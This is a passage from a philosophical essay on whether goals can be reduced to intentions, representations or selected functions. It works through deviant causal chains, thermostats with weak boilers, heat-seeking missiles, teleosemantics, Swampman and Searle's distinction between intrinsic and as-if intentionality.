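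But this doesn't make Goldman's proposal circular. Chemists had to pick out samples of water before they could discover that water is H2O, yet "H2O" doesn't define water in terms of itself. Intentional action could be explained in the same way if the brain processes involved turned out to have something in common, though Keil doubts that they would. Even then, an account of intention in terms of human neurons would not apply to a machine such as a missile. Armstrong's comparison is more open to the charge of circularity, because "malfunction" and "standard operation" seem to refer to functions. If Tugby is right that functions depend on goals, these terms presuppose goals.

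McDonnell offers a purely causal answer in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*. He argues that well-known deviant cases break Stephen Yablo's rule that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Roughly, the cause should include enough to produce the effect and no irrelevant detail. For example, if a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, the cause is that the target is red, and "scarlet" is too specific. The climber's desire might be too specific in the same way, since any sufficiently frightening thought would have loosened his grip.

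If this works, a reductionist has what Davidson despaired of finding. It would be harder to apply to a climber whose hands went weak only at the thought of dropping his partner. His letting go would then depend heavily on what he was thinking, but he still would not have done it on purpose.

### Does guidance bring the goal back in?

Harry Frankfurt disagreed with causal theorists. In a 1978 paper, he argued that whether a movement is an action depends on what happens while the person is moving, not on what happened beforehand. Specifically, it depends on "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance" (quoted in Aguilar 2021). In one of Frankfurt's examples, a driver lets his car coast downhill without touching the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, since he is ready to intervene if something goes wrong.

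Guidance gives the right answer about the climber, whose fingers are no longer under his control. But guiding a car seems to mean keeping it going where one wants, which sounds like goal-directed control. John Bishop, who defended the causal theory in a book, held that a satisfactory causal analysis must not mention exercises of control. Keil uses this rule against several later proposals, including Frederick Adams's proposal that the agent's feedback loop must stay intact until his part in the action is over.

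A reductionist could try to define guidance as persistence, so that a driver guides a car if she would correct its course when it drifted towards the verge. But the analysis of intention would then include most of the system-property theory, and intention was attractive because that theory has trouble with failed goals.

Perhaps the two can be combined. The content of an intention could determine which outcome is the goal, and persistence could distinguish movements that the intention guides from movements it merely sets off. This would not be circular, as long as someone could explain without mentioning goals how a state comes to be about an outcome.

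### What the failures show

Wilson and Sehon take the problem of deviant chains as evidence that the whole project of reduction has failed. According to a review of Sehon's 2005 book *Teleological Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he examines two attempts to analyse teleological notions in causal terms, by Alfred Mele and Christopher Peacocke, and argues that we should be sceptical about the prospects. But repeated failures don't prove that the project can't succeed, just as they didn't with the counterfactual analyses.

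Davidson drew a more modest conclusion. In 1963 he believed he could characterise the right way for desires and beliefs to cause an action in "non-circular terms". By 1978 he called his reduction "not definitional but ontological". He meant that when someone acts with an intention, we need not suppose any mysterious act of will in addition to her desires, her beliefs and the action they cause. This could be true even if nobody can define what it is to act with an intention. It should reassure people who worry that purposes are mysterious, but it doesn't give reductionists the definition they wanted.

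The teleological theory also has difficulties. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, describes a stalemate in which causal theorists lack a causal account of deviance and their opponents struggle with counterfactual situations. For example, Josephine could be going upstairs for her shoes even if she would forget them as soon as she saw her favourite toy. The cat that preferred salmon raises the same problem.

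### Does desire escape the circle?

Even if someone manages to state the right way, the causal theory still uses the word "desire", which may itself be a goal-word. Malcolm notes in a footnote that "she wants X" can mean either that she is aiming at X or only that she would like to have it. The cat at the mousehole would like some cream, but it is not waiting for cream. So desire in the weaker sense doesn't tell us what the cat's goal is, while to desire something in the stronger sense is already to aim at it.

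A causal theorist can reply that the cat crouches because it is thinking of one of the things it would like, and that this thing is its goal. But she must add that the thought has to cause the crouching in the right way, because the thought of cream could also make a cat crouch by giving it a cramp.

Another approach defines desire as a disposition. On a simple version, a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about. "Bring about" is a causal term, and the definition contains no obvious reference to goals. But it is hard to see how having this disposition differs from having the outcome as a goal. If the definition succeeds, a reductionist could apply it directly to goals and leave out desires.

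Davidson rejected such definitions because desires also appear in other ways, such as in feelings. Sehon rejects them for a different reason. In his dissertation, *Action Explanation and the Nature of Mental States* (1994), he argued that the teleological account of action gives strong reason to reject functionalism, a theory that treats mental states as the posits of an early, common-sense science of behaviour.

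Mark Okrent explicitly makes desire depend on goals. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, he asks how a lion differs from an iron bar. Both respond to their surroundings. The bar is in some ways more reliable, since it rusts whenever there is water vapour in the air, while a lion does not always crouch when it meets a buffalo. But the lion's responses, unlike the bar's, help it reach certain end states, such as eating the buffalo. Okrent thinks this is why we say that the lion perceives the buffalo but the bar does not perceive the vapour.

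Okrent introduces desire to explain why the lion hunts at some times and not at others. Since desires are meant to explain why an animal acts with the goal it has, he concludes that nothing could have desires unless it acted for ends. He allows that there can be ends without desires, for example in plants, but says that "there are no desires without natural ends". If he is right, the causal theorist's definition relies on goals in two ways, because desires depend on ends and so do perceptions and the beliefs we base on them.

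Okrent's argument is strongest against someone who uses desires to explain actions described in terms such as "hiding" or "hunting", which already refer to a goal. A reductionist could try to describe the lion's behaviour instead as movements that make the buffalo less likely to see her. This describes causes and probabilities without mentioning anything the lion is trying to do.

### Bennett's order of explanation

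Beliefs and desires are difficult to define separately because the effect of each on an animal's behavior depends on the other. Jonathan Bennett (1983), who objected to attributing goals to thermostats, argues in *Cognitive ethology* that we should therefore begin with a theory of goals and explain belief and desire as part of it.

Bennett starts with an idea from Charles Taylor. An animal's situation and build may be such that if it does A, it will soon become G. He writes this as "A/G". A cat beside a slow mouse might be pouncing/fed, meaning that if it pounced, it would soon be fed. Like the description of the lion's movements, this is only a claim about what would lead to what.

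On a simple theory, an animal has G as its goal if it does whatever it can that would lead to G. Bennett points out that no animal fits this description. He could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times, and the animal would go hungry because it wouldn't know about his decision. He therefore requires that the animal do whatever it "registers" as leading to G. This fits the cat at the mousehole, because a cat can register that waiting will lead to a mouse even when the hole is empty.

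Bennett treats belief as a kind of registration, and desire and intention as kinds of goal. He is not much concerned about exactly where belief begins. We confidently attribute beliefs and desires to people and apes, less confidently to monkeys, and not at all to some simpler animals, which may still have goals. Since intentions are only one kind of goal on this view, explaining all goals by intentions is like explaining what a vehicle is by describing racing cars.

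Animals must also meet the condition that thermostats failed, which is that no single mechanism may explain all the behaviour. Suppose an animal seems to avoid leopards. If it always makes the same movement in response to the same smell, we can explain its behaviour without mentioning leopards. To find out, we should give it other evidence of leopards, such as sounds, and put it in places where the usual movement would not help. If it still gets away, Bennett thinks we have some justification for explaining its behaviour by a goal.

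*Folk-Psychological Explanations* applies this condition to a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. If one simple mechanism links the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue, Bennett thinks we were wrong to say the chameleon wanted the fly. Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be catching them intentionally. Bennett answers that it could if it recognised flies by many different kinds of clue. He adds that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether we have discovered it. A simple heat-seeking missile, with one kind of sensor and one way of steering, would probably fail this condition for the same reason.

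If Bennett is right, an intention is a kind of goal, so the second premise is true and the objection succeeds. A reductive analysis of goals might still be possible. Registration explains much of what intention was meant to explain, and it might be possible to explain registration without mentioning either goals or intentions.

### What the ways out cost

A defender of intention could stop trying to reduce goals to intentions. Tremel's intention could then explain the Sidewinder's goal without circularity, as sunlight explains moonlight. But this would not explain what goals are in general, any more than moonlight's dependence on the Sun explains what light is.

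So this defender has to accept people's purposes without defining them further, and give up Nagel's hope of putting every statement about goals into mechanistic terms. She can still say much about how people's purposes relate to their beliefs and actions. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, argues that many everyday explanations of action are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physics. This would let her keep Davidson's "because", although a reductionist could not use it.

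Another option is that people and machines have goals in different senses. A person's goal would be what she intends, while a machine's goal would be the outcome towards which its parts are organised. We could then explain a machine's goal without mentioning intention, so it would not matter whether intention itself involves goals. But we do not seem to be punning when we say that Tremel and his missile were both aiming at the Su-22, as we would be if we said that a river and a financier both had banks.

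Animals make the division harder to maintain. A cat seems to have goals in the same sense as a person, and it is hard to say at what point among simpler animals the other sense applies instead. Even a woman lifting a glass of water has both kinds of goal at once, since she intends to drink and feedback steers her hand. The philosopher also has to explain how a machine can fail to reach its goal, which raises the difficulties of the system-property theory again.

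A determined reductionist will prefer to explain goals by intentions first, and then explain intentions in physical terms. Malcolm thought that if the second step succeeded, the first would fail. He argued that if physiology fully explained the movements of a man climbing a ladder to get his hat, the man would have moved the same way without that intention, so the intention would explain nothing.

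The natural reply is that the man's intention is a state of his brain, so without it he would not have moved as he did. Malcolm dismissed this reply, partly because he thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain. This reason is not very convincing, because a computer's program affects what the computer does even though it would be odd to look for the program's location apart from the circuits.

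A more serious problem for the two-step reduction is explaining what intentions are about. *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (Koons 1998) reports that several philosophers, including Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explain intentionality by teleology, because a false belief resembles a malfunction and few other physical notions leave room for error. But if functions depend on goals, as Tugby holds, a reductionist who accepts this account argues in a circle, explaining goals by intentions, what intentions are about by functions, and functions by goals.

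She can break this circle by explaining functions through natural selection. Her analysis would then ultimately rest on a history of selection, and she would have to explain why such a history could not give a system its goal directly, without an intention.

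## Can a physical device represent a goal?

An intention to catch a mouse can settle what a cat's goal is because the intention is about a mouse. A reductionist might keep this aboutness and leave out the rest of intention, by supposing that any system with a goal contains a representation of that goal. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can misrepresent it. If someone could explain, without mentioning goals, how a state comes to stand for something, this account of goals would not be circular, and it might apply to machines that intend nothing.

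### The dial and the weak boiler

Edward Manier proposed a theory of this kind in 1971. Frederick Adams developed it in a 1979 paper and Roger Faber in a 1986 book. In Adams's version, as Tugby describes it, a feedback system takes its signals from an inner representation of the target, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, the dial's position could be this representation.

Suppose a thermostat dial is set to 20°C, but the boiler is so weak that in midwinter it can't heat the room above 16°C, even running day and night. If someone opens the door for a minute and the room cools to 14°C, it warms up to 16°C again. Someone who looked only at the temperature the system ends up at, or returns to after a disturbance, might conclude that its goal was 16°C. On Adams's theory, the goal is 20°C because the dial position represents 20°C, and the system is failing to reach it.

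In the flat next door, an identical boiler is also too weak to reach its setting, but its dial is at 24°C. The two flats behave alike all winter. With stronger boilers, one would stop warming at 20°C and the other at 24°C, so a theory based on counterfactuals can also tell them apart. But that theory has to explain, without mentioning a goal, what makes the counterfactuals true. Adams can point to the dials, which are in different positions now.

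The theory also helps with the scientists who search for a non-existent element, since their representation of it could control what they do.

### Does the dial position stand for anything?

Tugby points out that the theory requires the thermostat to literally represent 20°C. It is not enough that we talk as if it did, or that a person can read the dial to find out which temperature the thermostat maintains. If the dial position represented 20°C only because people read it that way, the goal would depend on people, but the cybernetic theorists thought that a machine's goal was intrinsic to the machine.

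The numerals on the dial of Bird's thermostat have slipped, so it heats the room to 18°C when the dial is set to 20. If the numerals determine what the dial's position represents, it represents 20°C, but only because of what the numerals mean to people. If the mechanism determines what the position represents, it represents 18°C and the thermostat is achieving its goal. So Adams can't say both that the thermostat's goal is intrinsic and that the thermostat is failing to achieve it.

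Tugby cites Woodfield for the view that talk of representation in devices such as thermostats relies on an analogy with minds. Simplicity alone is a weak reason to deny that a thermostat can represent anything, though many people will feel that it is too simple. Tree rings are simpler still, and they carry information about the tree's age. Anyone making this objection needs to name something that representation requires and thermostats lack.

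Tugby suggests that representing a goal requires intentionality, because people can represent things that do not exist. If so, the objections about circularity and metaphor both apply again. A defender could reply that a thermostat never has to represent anything unreal, because many rooms are at 20°C, even if this one never reaches it. That reply works less well for a missile that pursues a flare when there is no aircraft in the sky.

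Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that inner representations lead to circularity. A thermostat shows how a circle could arise. The position of its dial determines the temperature at which the boiler switches off, but it also determines how far the metal strip bends before that happens, and it affects the gas bill. If we say the dial represents the temperature rather than one of these other things because the thermostat is trying to control the temperature, we have used the goal to identify the representation that was supposed to identify the goal.

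Adams replied to Ehring in 1986. In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele defend a position rooted in the cybernetic theory, and say that people abandoned cybernetic models too early because of disputes about intentionality. They favour Fred Dretske's account of representation, so whether their theory is circular depends partly on whether Dretske's account mentions goals.

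### Smoke, cats and flares

Dretske's theory is one of several that explain what a state is about by what causes it or regularly occurs with it. Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, although nobody intends them to mean this. Philosophers call this natural meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, natural meaning cannot be false. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but someone can say or think that a healthy patient has measles.

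The crudest causal theory is that an inner state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Cats and crumpled paper have both caused the same state, so the theory implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. It also arises for the Sidewinder missile. Engines and flares put its seeker into the same state, so the theory implies that the state represents "engine or flare" and that a missile following a flare has made no mistake.

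Goals complicate causal theories of representation. A cat can cause someone to think of cats, but a room at 20°C does not cause a thermostat's dial to be set to 20. The dial setting may cause the room to reach 20°C, but not if the boiler is too weak. A causal theorist could respond by starting with the sensor, a metal strip that bends by a certain amount at 20°C. Turning the dial to 20 makes the switch open when the strip has bent by that amount. If that bend stands for 20°C, perhaps the dial position does too, since it selects the bend at which heating stops. This would work even if the room never got that warm. But the argument still needs an account of what makes the sensor's states stand for anything.

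Dretske began with a strict form of natural meaning called indication. One event indicates a state of affairs if, given the event and certain background conditions, the probability of that state of affairs is one. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if the bell never rings otherwise in that neighbourhood. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to press them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Similarly, a strong signal in the seeker might indicate an aircraft on a test range where nobody uses flares or other decoys, but it indicates only a source of heat over a battlefield full of flares.

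Indication leaves no room for error, since a signal that occurs without an aircraft doesn't indicate one. Dretske's 1986 solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a state with the function of indicating aircraft could occur when there is none.

A device's function can determine what its states represent. The height of the column in a mercury thermometer depends on both air temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories says that the tube's function determines which of them it measures. That function presumably comes from the people who use the tube. If a missile seeker's function also comes from people, Dretske's theory still depends on intentions, unless functions can have another source.

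### Fodor's attempt to do without functions

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without mentioning functions. Suppose dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and so do foxes in poor light. Fodor's idea was that foxes can cause the state only because dogs can. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped causing it (say, because the person bought better glasses), dogs would still cause it. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and he concluded from it that the state means "dog" and that applying it to a fox is a mistake.

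The proposal is clever because it describes only laws and how they depend on one another, without obviously mentioning goals, functions or meanings. But it gives the wrong result for the Sidewinder, or at least not the one we wanted. If engineers built jet engines that gave off no heat, aircraft would stop triggering the seeker, but flares would still trigger it. The connection with flares therefore doesn't depend on the connection with aircraft. Both depend on heat, so heat is the better candidate for what the seeker's state is about.

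Flares do depend on aircraft in one way, since people make and release them only because missiles pursue engines. But this dependence is historical, and Fodor counted only dependence that holds at a single time. Otherwise his theory would wrongly imply that salivating means "food" in a dog that Pavlov trained to salivate at the sound of a bell, since the bell had this effect only because food already did.

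Fodor was explaining thoughts, and he could accept that a seeker represents nothing except heat. His theory has other problems as an account of thoughts. Critics have pointed out that a well-placed electrode could produce the same brain state whether or not dogs could, so the electrode's effect does not depend on the effect of dogs. They have also asked why foxes should be able to affect someone's neurons only because dogs can. A natural answer is that the state already means "dog" and the person mistakes foxes for dogs. If that is the only answer, the theory relies on the meaning it was supposed to explain.

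### The loop

Functions explain error more easily than causes do, but they bring back the circle that threatened the attempt to explain goals by intentions. Consider three claims:

1. A system has a goal because it contains a state that represents the goal.
2. A state represents something because it has a certain function.
3. A thing has a function because it contributes to the goal of some system.

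Adams defended the first claim, Dretske the second and Tugby the third. Each is plausible and looks informative by itself, but together they explain nothing because they are circular. Someone who accepted all three would have to say that the thermostat has the goal of 20°C because its dial represents 20°C, that the dial represents 20°C because it has the function of setting that temperature, and that it has this function because it contributes to the goal of 20°C.

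Garson raises this problem for Manier and Adams, and notes that most accounts of biological information appeal to function. He also gives a reason to explain representation by function rather than function by representation. Functions seem to be much more widespread, since the heart, for example, has a function but represents nothing.

The loop would be harmless if the first and last steps concerned different goals. Christopher Boorse, who accepts the third claim, holds that an organism's highest goals are survival and reproduction. A cat's eyes might then have their function because they contribute to its survival, represent a mouse because of that function, and so help give the cat the goal of catching that mouse. This explanation isn't circular as long as the cat has the goal of surviving without representing survival. But then the first claim isn't true of every goal, and we still need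 another explanation of the most basic ones. The explanation also can't start from survival for a Sidewinder missile, which has no goal of surviving because it is built to explode.

So anyone who wants to avoid the loop must reject at least one of the claims for at least some goals or functions. Fodor rejected the second. Tugby rejects the first as an explanation of what goals are. Philosophers who explain representation by functions most often reject the third and say that functions depend on history.

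### How selection could break the loop

In 1984 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory of this kind, and Karen Neander later developed another. Philosophers call these theories, along with Dretske's later work, teleosemantics. In 1991 Neander defined function without referring to goals. On her definition, a trait's function is roughly whatever earlier traits of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that trait.

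The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories describes a hypothetical mutation in rabbits that connects certain neurons to the eyes. These neurons fire, more or less reliably, when a dog is near, and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs find fewer of the rabbits with the mutation, so these rabbits leave more offspring, and the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population. On a teleosemantic theory, the neurons now have the function of responding to dogs, and if they fire at a tree stump, they misrepresent it as a dog, because tree stumps played no part in the mutation's success.

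This may be circular in a different way. A trait's function depends on what earlier traits of the same type did, but biologists often sort traits into types by their functions, as when they call a deformed organ a heart although it can't pump. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg replied in 2012 that we can identify the type by inheritance instead. We trace the line of organs that connects ancestors to descendants, and divide it where selection for pumping began and ended. This seems to avoid the circularity, since nobody has to know the organ's function beforehand.

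A function of this sort does not depend on what usually happens, so a mechanism can have it and still fail, as a theory of failed goals requires. Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, gives the example of a rumoured ability of human babies to hibernate instantly when they fall into very cold water. Hardly any baby needs it, but if it has saved enough babies for selection to preserve the genes, it still has that function in all the others. She adds that cognitive mechanisms are especially likely to fail because they depend on conditions outside the body.

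Millikan also explains how a state can represent something that none of its predecessors represented. A copying machine's function is to copy whatever pattern someone puts into it. If someone puts in a new drawing, the machine's function is to copy that drawing, even if no machine has copied it before. Similarly, we could say that the function of a thermostat's dial is to bring the room to whatever temperature matches the dial's position. At 20, its function is to bring the room to 20°C, even in the flat with the weak boiler.

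### Magnetic bacteria and the Sidewinder

Selection may not determine exactly what a state represents. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. It is natural to say that their magnets misinformed them about where the oxygen-free water is, but we could also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

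The Sidewinder is a similar case. Perhaps its seeker's function is to indicate aircraft, so indicating a flare is an error. Or perhaps the seeker's function is to indicate heat, and finding an aircraft by its heat is the job of the whole weapon. Successful tests fit both descriptions, because the seeker located the aircraft by locating the heat.

Dretske's first answer was that only a creature that can learn represents anything definite. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, such as by its smell, sound or tracks, no fixed list of signals covers them all, so the animal's inner state stands for the distant thing. This resembles Bennett's condition about single mechanisms, and a simple heat-seeking missile would fail both. Barry Loewer objected that every animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of signals is always complete in the end. The condition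 also seems to rule out representations that depend on innate senses. By 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Millikan answered by looking at the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer, as well as the system that produces it. On this view, the state represents whatever had to be present for the consumer to do its job. The bacteria swim where their magnets point, which kept their ancestors alive because it led them to low-oxygen water. The state therefore represents that water, and the bar magnet causes an error. In the missile, the steering and the warhead use the seeker's signal, and they do their job only if the signal leads to an aircraft. By the same reasoning, the signal represents an aircraft, and the flare causes an error.

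This gives the verdict most people want, but that verdict depends on what we take the warhead's job to be. For the bacteria, the answer comes from what helped their ancestors survive, whereas for the missile it presumably comes from people who wanted a weapon to bring down aircraft.

### Can engineers do the selecting?

Missiles have a history of selection, although they don't reproduce. Engineers test several designs, keep the ones that hit their targets and build more of them. Millikan holds that we can analyse the purposes of artefacts in terms of causal patterns like those in biology, and she uses artefacts freely as examples.

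If we want to explain all representation by functions, those functions can't depend on minds that already represent things. They have to come from selection that is blind, or at least not deliberate. Engineers choose a missile's design on purpose, so any functions it gets from their choices don't meet this condition.

A teleosemanticist can still avoid circularity by explaining the missile's representations in two stages, neither of which presupposes what it explains. Blind selection and learning gave the engineers brains that can represent aircraft, and the engineers then used this ability to build seekers whose states have the function of indicating aircraft. However, the missile's goal now depends on people's intentions, and the inner-representation theory was supposed to make it independent of them. Adams's theory adds that the intention works through a state inside the missile that remains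 there after Tremel fires it.

A machine that learned for itself might gain functions without depending on its makers in this way. On Dretske's view, learning gives a state a function by recruiting it to cause a movement because of what it indicates. But Fodor asked what makes the training about one thing and not another. Suppose a teacher trains someone to produce a signal for dogs without ever showing him a fox, and he later produces the signal for a fox. This seems to be a mistake, but he would have done the same if a fox had appeared during the training, so we could equally say that he had learned a signal for "dog or fox". If we reply that the teacher meant him to learn about dogs, the theory depends on the teacher's intentions. A theorist could appeal instead to what rewarded the signal, since an animal that finds food by its own efforts needs no teacher. But for a machine, somebody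 usually has to decide what counts as a reward.

### A device with no past

If functions come only from history, something without the right history has none. The best-known example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a living man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman behaves just as the man would. But according to theories on which content requires a history of selection, none of his states is about anything, at least until he has had time to learn. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among the philosophers whose theories this example threatens. Godfrey-Smith (1998) writes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that these theories have an advantage in explaining error but are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its past.

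The thermostat that a storm assembled in a scrapyard is a simpler case of the same kind. Its dial, if it has one, has no function and so represents nothing. On Adams's theory of goals, the device therefore has no goal, even though it keeps the shed at 20°C. Similarly, a Sidewinder missile assembled by a storm would not have the goal of hitting a jet, even though it would chase the nearest one and the pilot would be wise to release flares.

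Adams seems to have accepted this sort of consequence. In *Functions and Goal Directedness*, Enç and Adams (1992) treat a system's dispositions as insufficient to determine whether it has a function or is goal-directed. Two devices could therefore be disposed to behave identically in every circumstance and still have different goals, as Bird said of his two thermostats. This view differs greatly from the original cybernetic idea that we can find a machine's purpose in how it works.

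Teleosemanticists have a reasonable reply to Swampman. Most say they are investigating what representation is, not what people would call a representation. People can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, but a liquid that only looked like water would not be water. Similarly, Swampman may only look like something that has thoughts. This reply is harder to accept for goals, because we don't attribute a goal to the storm's missile just because of how it looks. Its behaviour is as plastic and persistent as any factory-made missile's, and we can predict what it will do by assuming that it is after the jet.

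Other philosophers try to define functions without requiring natural selection. Koons builds on proposals by Charles Taylor and Larry Wright, and defines teleology by higher-order causation. Roughly, a thing is there for the sake of an effect if the fact that it produces this effect helps to cause it to be there. Natural selection is one way this can happen, but it need not be the only one. The definition avoids circularity because it mentions causes and not goals. It does not obviously give the scrapyard thermostat a function, at least on its first day, because what the parts would do together did not cause the storm to assemble them.

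*Teleological Functionalism* goes further and argues that knowing what served a creature's ancestors isn't enough to set a standard for what the creature is doing now. It proposes basing functions on a system's present organisation. On that account, the scrapyard thermostat might represent something. But if the organisation that matters is organisation towards a goal, the account relies on the third claim again and is circular.

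### Does selection set a real standard?

The metaphor objection can also apply to selection. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, asks why anyone should take talk of "success" and "failure" in evolution literally. In an explanation by selection, pumping blood helps to explain why there are hearts and making a thumping noise doesn't, but this only shows which effect matters to the explanation. The Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field does not, yet nobody thinks its gravity is literally for making tides. Some families of organisms die out and others survive, but it isn't clear that the survivors have met a standard. Bauer quotes William James, who argued in 1890 that an organ is useful only to someone who already treats survival as an end.

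Bauer himself does not accept the sceptical conclusion. He thinks there are literal standards in nature, but that it takes more than a history of selection to produce them. Many teleosemanticists would say he is asking for too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, they usually call functions "normative" only in the sense that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

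This modest sense may be enough for failed goals. To say that the weak boiler is failing, we need a fact that makes 20°C the goal rather than 16°C, but we don't need to say that the room ought to be warmer. If a history of selection can provide that fact, the word "failing" describes the boiler accurately. The sceptic's best remaining question is whether history picks out a single outcome, and the bacteria show that the answer is not straightforward.

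### If nobody can explain aboutness

Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that intentionality could not be a physical relation, because a physical relation holds only between things that exist. If the sun shines on a garden, there must be a sun and a garden. But a boy can love Santa Claus even though Santa Claus does not exist.

One reply is that we can build thoughts about unreal things out of thoughts about real ones. A thought about a unicorn might combine thoughts about horses, horns and foreheads, all of which exist. Anyone who explains representation by functions can give a second reply. A mechanism that would make a baby hibernate in cold water can have that function even in a baby that never goes near cold water. It has the function because of what happened to other babies, so this baby needs no relation to a hibernation that never occurs. Similarly, a seeker's state could be about an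 absent aircraft because of the aircraft that earlier seekers found.

The second reply does not extend easily to an element that has never existed, because nobody's ancestors benefited from finding it. A teleosemanticist would have to combine the two replies and say that the scientists' idea of the element consists of simpler ideas, such as that of a metal with a certain weight, which do have a suitable history. Philosophers disagree about whether this works in every case. Chisholm's argument is therefore not decisive, but it shows that a theory of representation needs more than a causal connection between a state and what it is about.

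Even if Chisholm was right that nobody can explain intentionality in physical terms, it doesn't follow that intentionality involves goals. A belief about the weather has intentionality without aiming at anything. Someone could therefore treat representation as basic and still say, without using a goal-word, that a system has a goal if a representation of an outcome controls its behaviour. This would break the loop at the second claim, since representation would no longer depend on functions, but it would not give Nagel the mechanistic account he wanted.

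If Brentano was also right that only mental phenomena have intentionality, then on this analysis, only things with minds have goals. The position of the dial could stand for 20°C only because people use it that way, just as they use the word "dog" to stand for dogs. But a philosopher could agree with Chisholm that intentionality is basic and still reject Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena have it.

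Tugby also gives up on reduction, but he starts from powers rather than representation. He holds that some of a system's powers are directed at ends, and that these powers ground many cases of goal-directedness. If a thermostat with a weak boiler has such a power, it could be failing at a goal of reaching 20°C in an empty house, even if nothing in the house represented that temperature.

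## Is it ever literally true that a machine intends something?

Tugby's second objection was that an inorganic system can have intentionality only metaphorically. If a pilot shouts that the missile behind him wants his left engine, nobody thinks he is describing the missile's mind. But he could be speaking non-literally in several ways, and they have different consequences for explaining the missile's goal by its intention.

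Someone who says that a missile intends something might be saying something false but useful, as a weather forecaster does when she says that a storm can't make up its mind. In that case the missile has no intention, so its goal can't come from an intention of its own.

He might instead be using "wants" in an extended sense that makes his statement true, just as we say that tables have legs and rivers have mouths, which hardly anyone hears as figures of speech any more. "Wants" would then refer to something real in the missile, and we could ask whether it is enough like an intention to determine what the missile's goal is. But if "the missile wants the engine" only means that the engine is the missile's goal, the statement is true but doesn't explain why the missile has that goal.

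Or the pilot might be talking indirectly about people. "The tax form wants your date of birth" is true because some officials want it. On this reading, the pilot is describing whoever built or fired the missile, and his statement can be true even if the missile intends nothing.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), draws similar distinctions with three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" literally attributes to the speaker a feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this feeling's intentionality intrinsic, meaning only that it is real. "My lawn is thirsty" attributes no intentionality. The lawn is dry, and its owner describes it as if it were thirsty because she would be thirsty after going that long without water. The third sentence states that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French. The French words literally have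 this meaning, but only because French speakers use them that way, so their intentionality is derived.

Searle thinks his thermostat, like the lawn, has only as-if intentionality, which is no more a kind of intentionality than a toy gun is a kind of gun. He is happy to say that the thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and he expects such remarks to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors die. But he thinks they are irrelevant to psychology, because they do not imply that the thermostat has any mental states.

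Searle accepts that derived intentionality is real, so a missile's states could literally be about something. But a sentence about thirst is not thirsty, and a map of California has no intentions. Engineers might similarly give a state of the missile's seeker the meaning "aircraft ahead" without giving the missile an intention to hit the aircraft. Derived intentionality therefore helps to answer the metaphor objection about aboutness, but not the one about intending.

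Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must attribute minds to everything. Everything obeys laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and anything that behaves regularly behaves as if it were following a rule or acting on a desire. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were following the rule S = ½gt², which gives the distance it falls in time t. If behaving as if one had a desire were the same as having one, the stone would want to reach the centre of the Earth.

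This is a good argument against the view that all as-if descriptions are equally good, but few people hold that view. A missile turns when its target turns, whereas a falling stone does not go round a ledge to reach the ground. So an opponent can distinguish missiles from stones and still deny that missiles differ in kind from people.

Searle's example of the gut works better against this opponent. An article in a pharmacology journal called the gastrointestinal tract "a highly intelligent organ" because it senses the quantity and chemical composition of food and adjusts how fast it moves the food. The gut behaves much more flexibly than a stone, but Searle thinks nobody can seriously believe that it makes decisions as the brain does. If he is right, flexible behaviour is not enough for a mind, and he needs to say what else is required.

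Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His replies might convince people outside that someone in the room understood Chinese, although he would understand none of it. He concluded that if following the program gives him no understanding, running it gives a computer none either. The same reasoning would apply to a computer that printed "I intend to finish by Friday".

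Searle accepted that a machine could think, and so could literally intend something. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* counts brains as machines, and allows that something else could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. On his view, a Sidewinder missile does not intend anything, and better software would not change that. He left it to science to discover which causal powers matter, so it is difficult to check his verdict on any particular machine.

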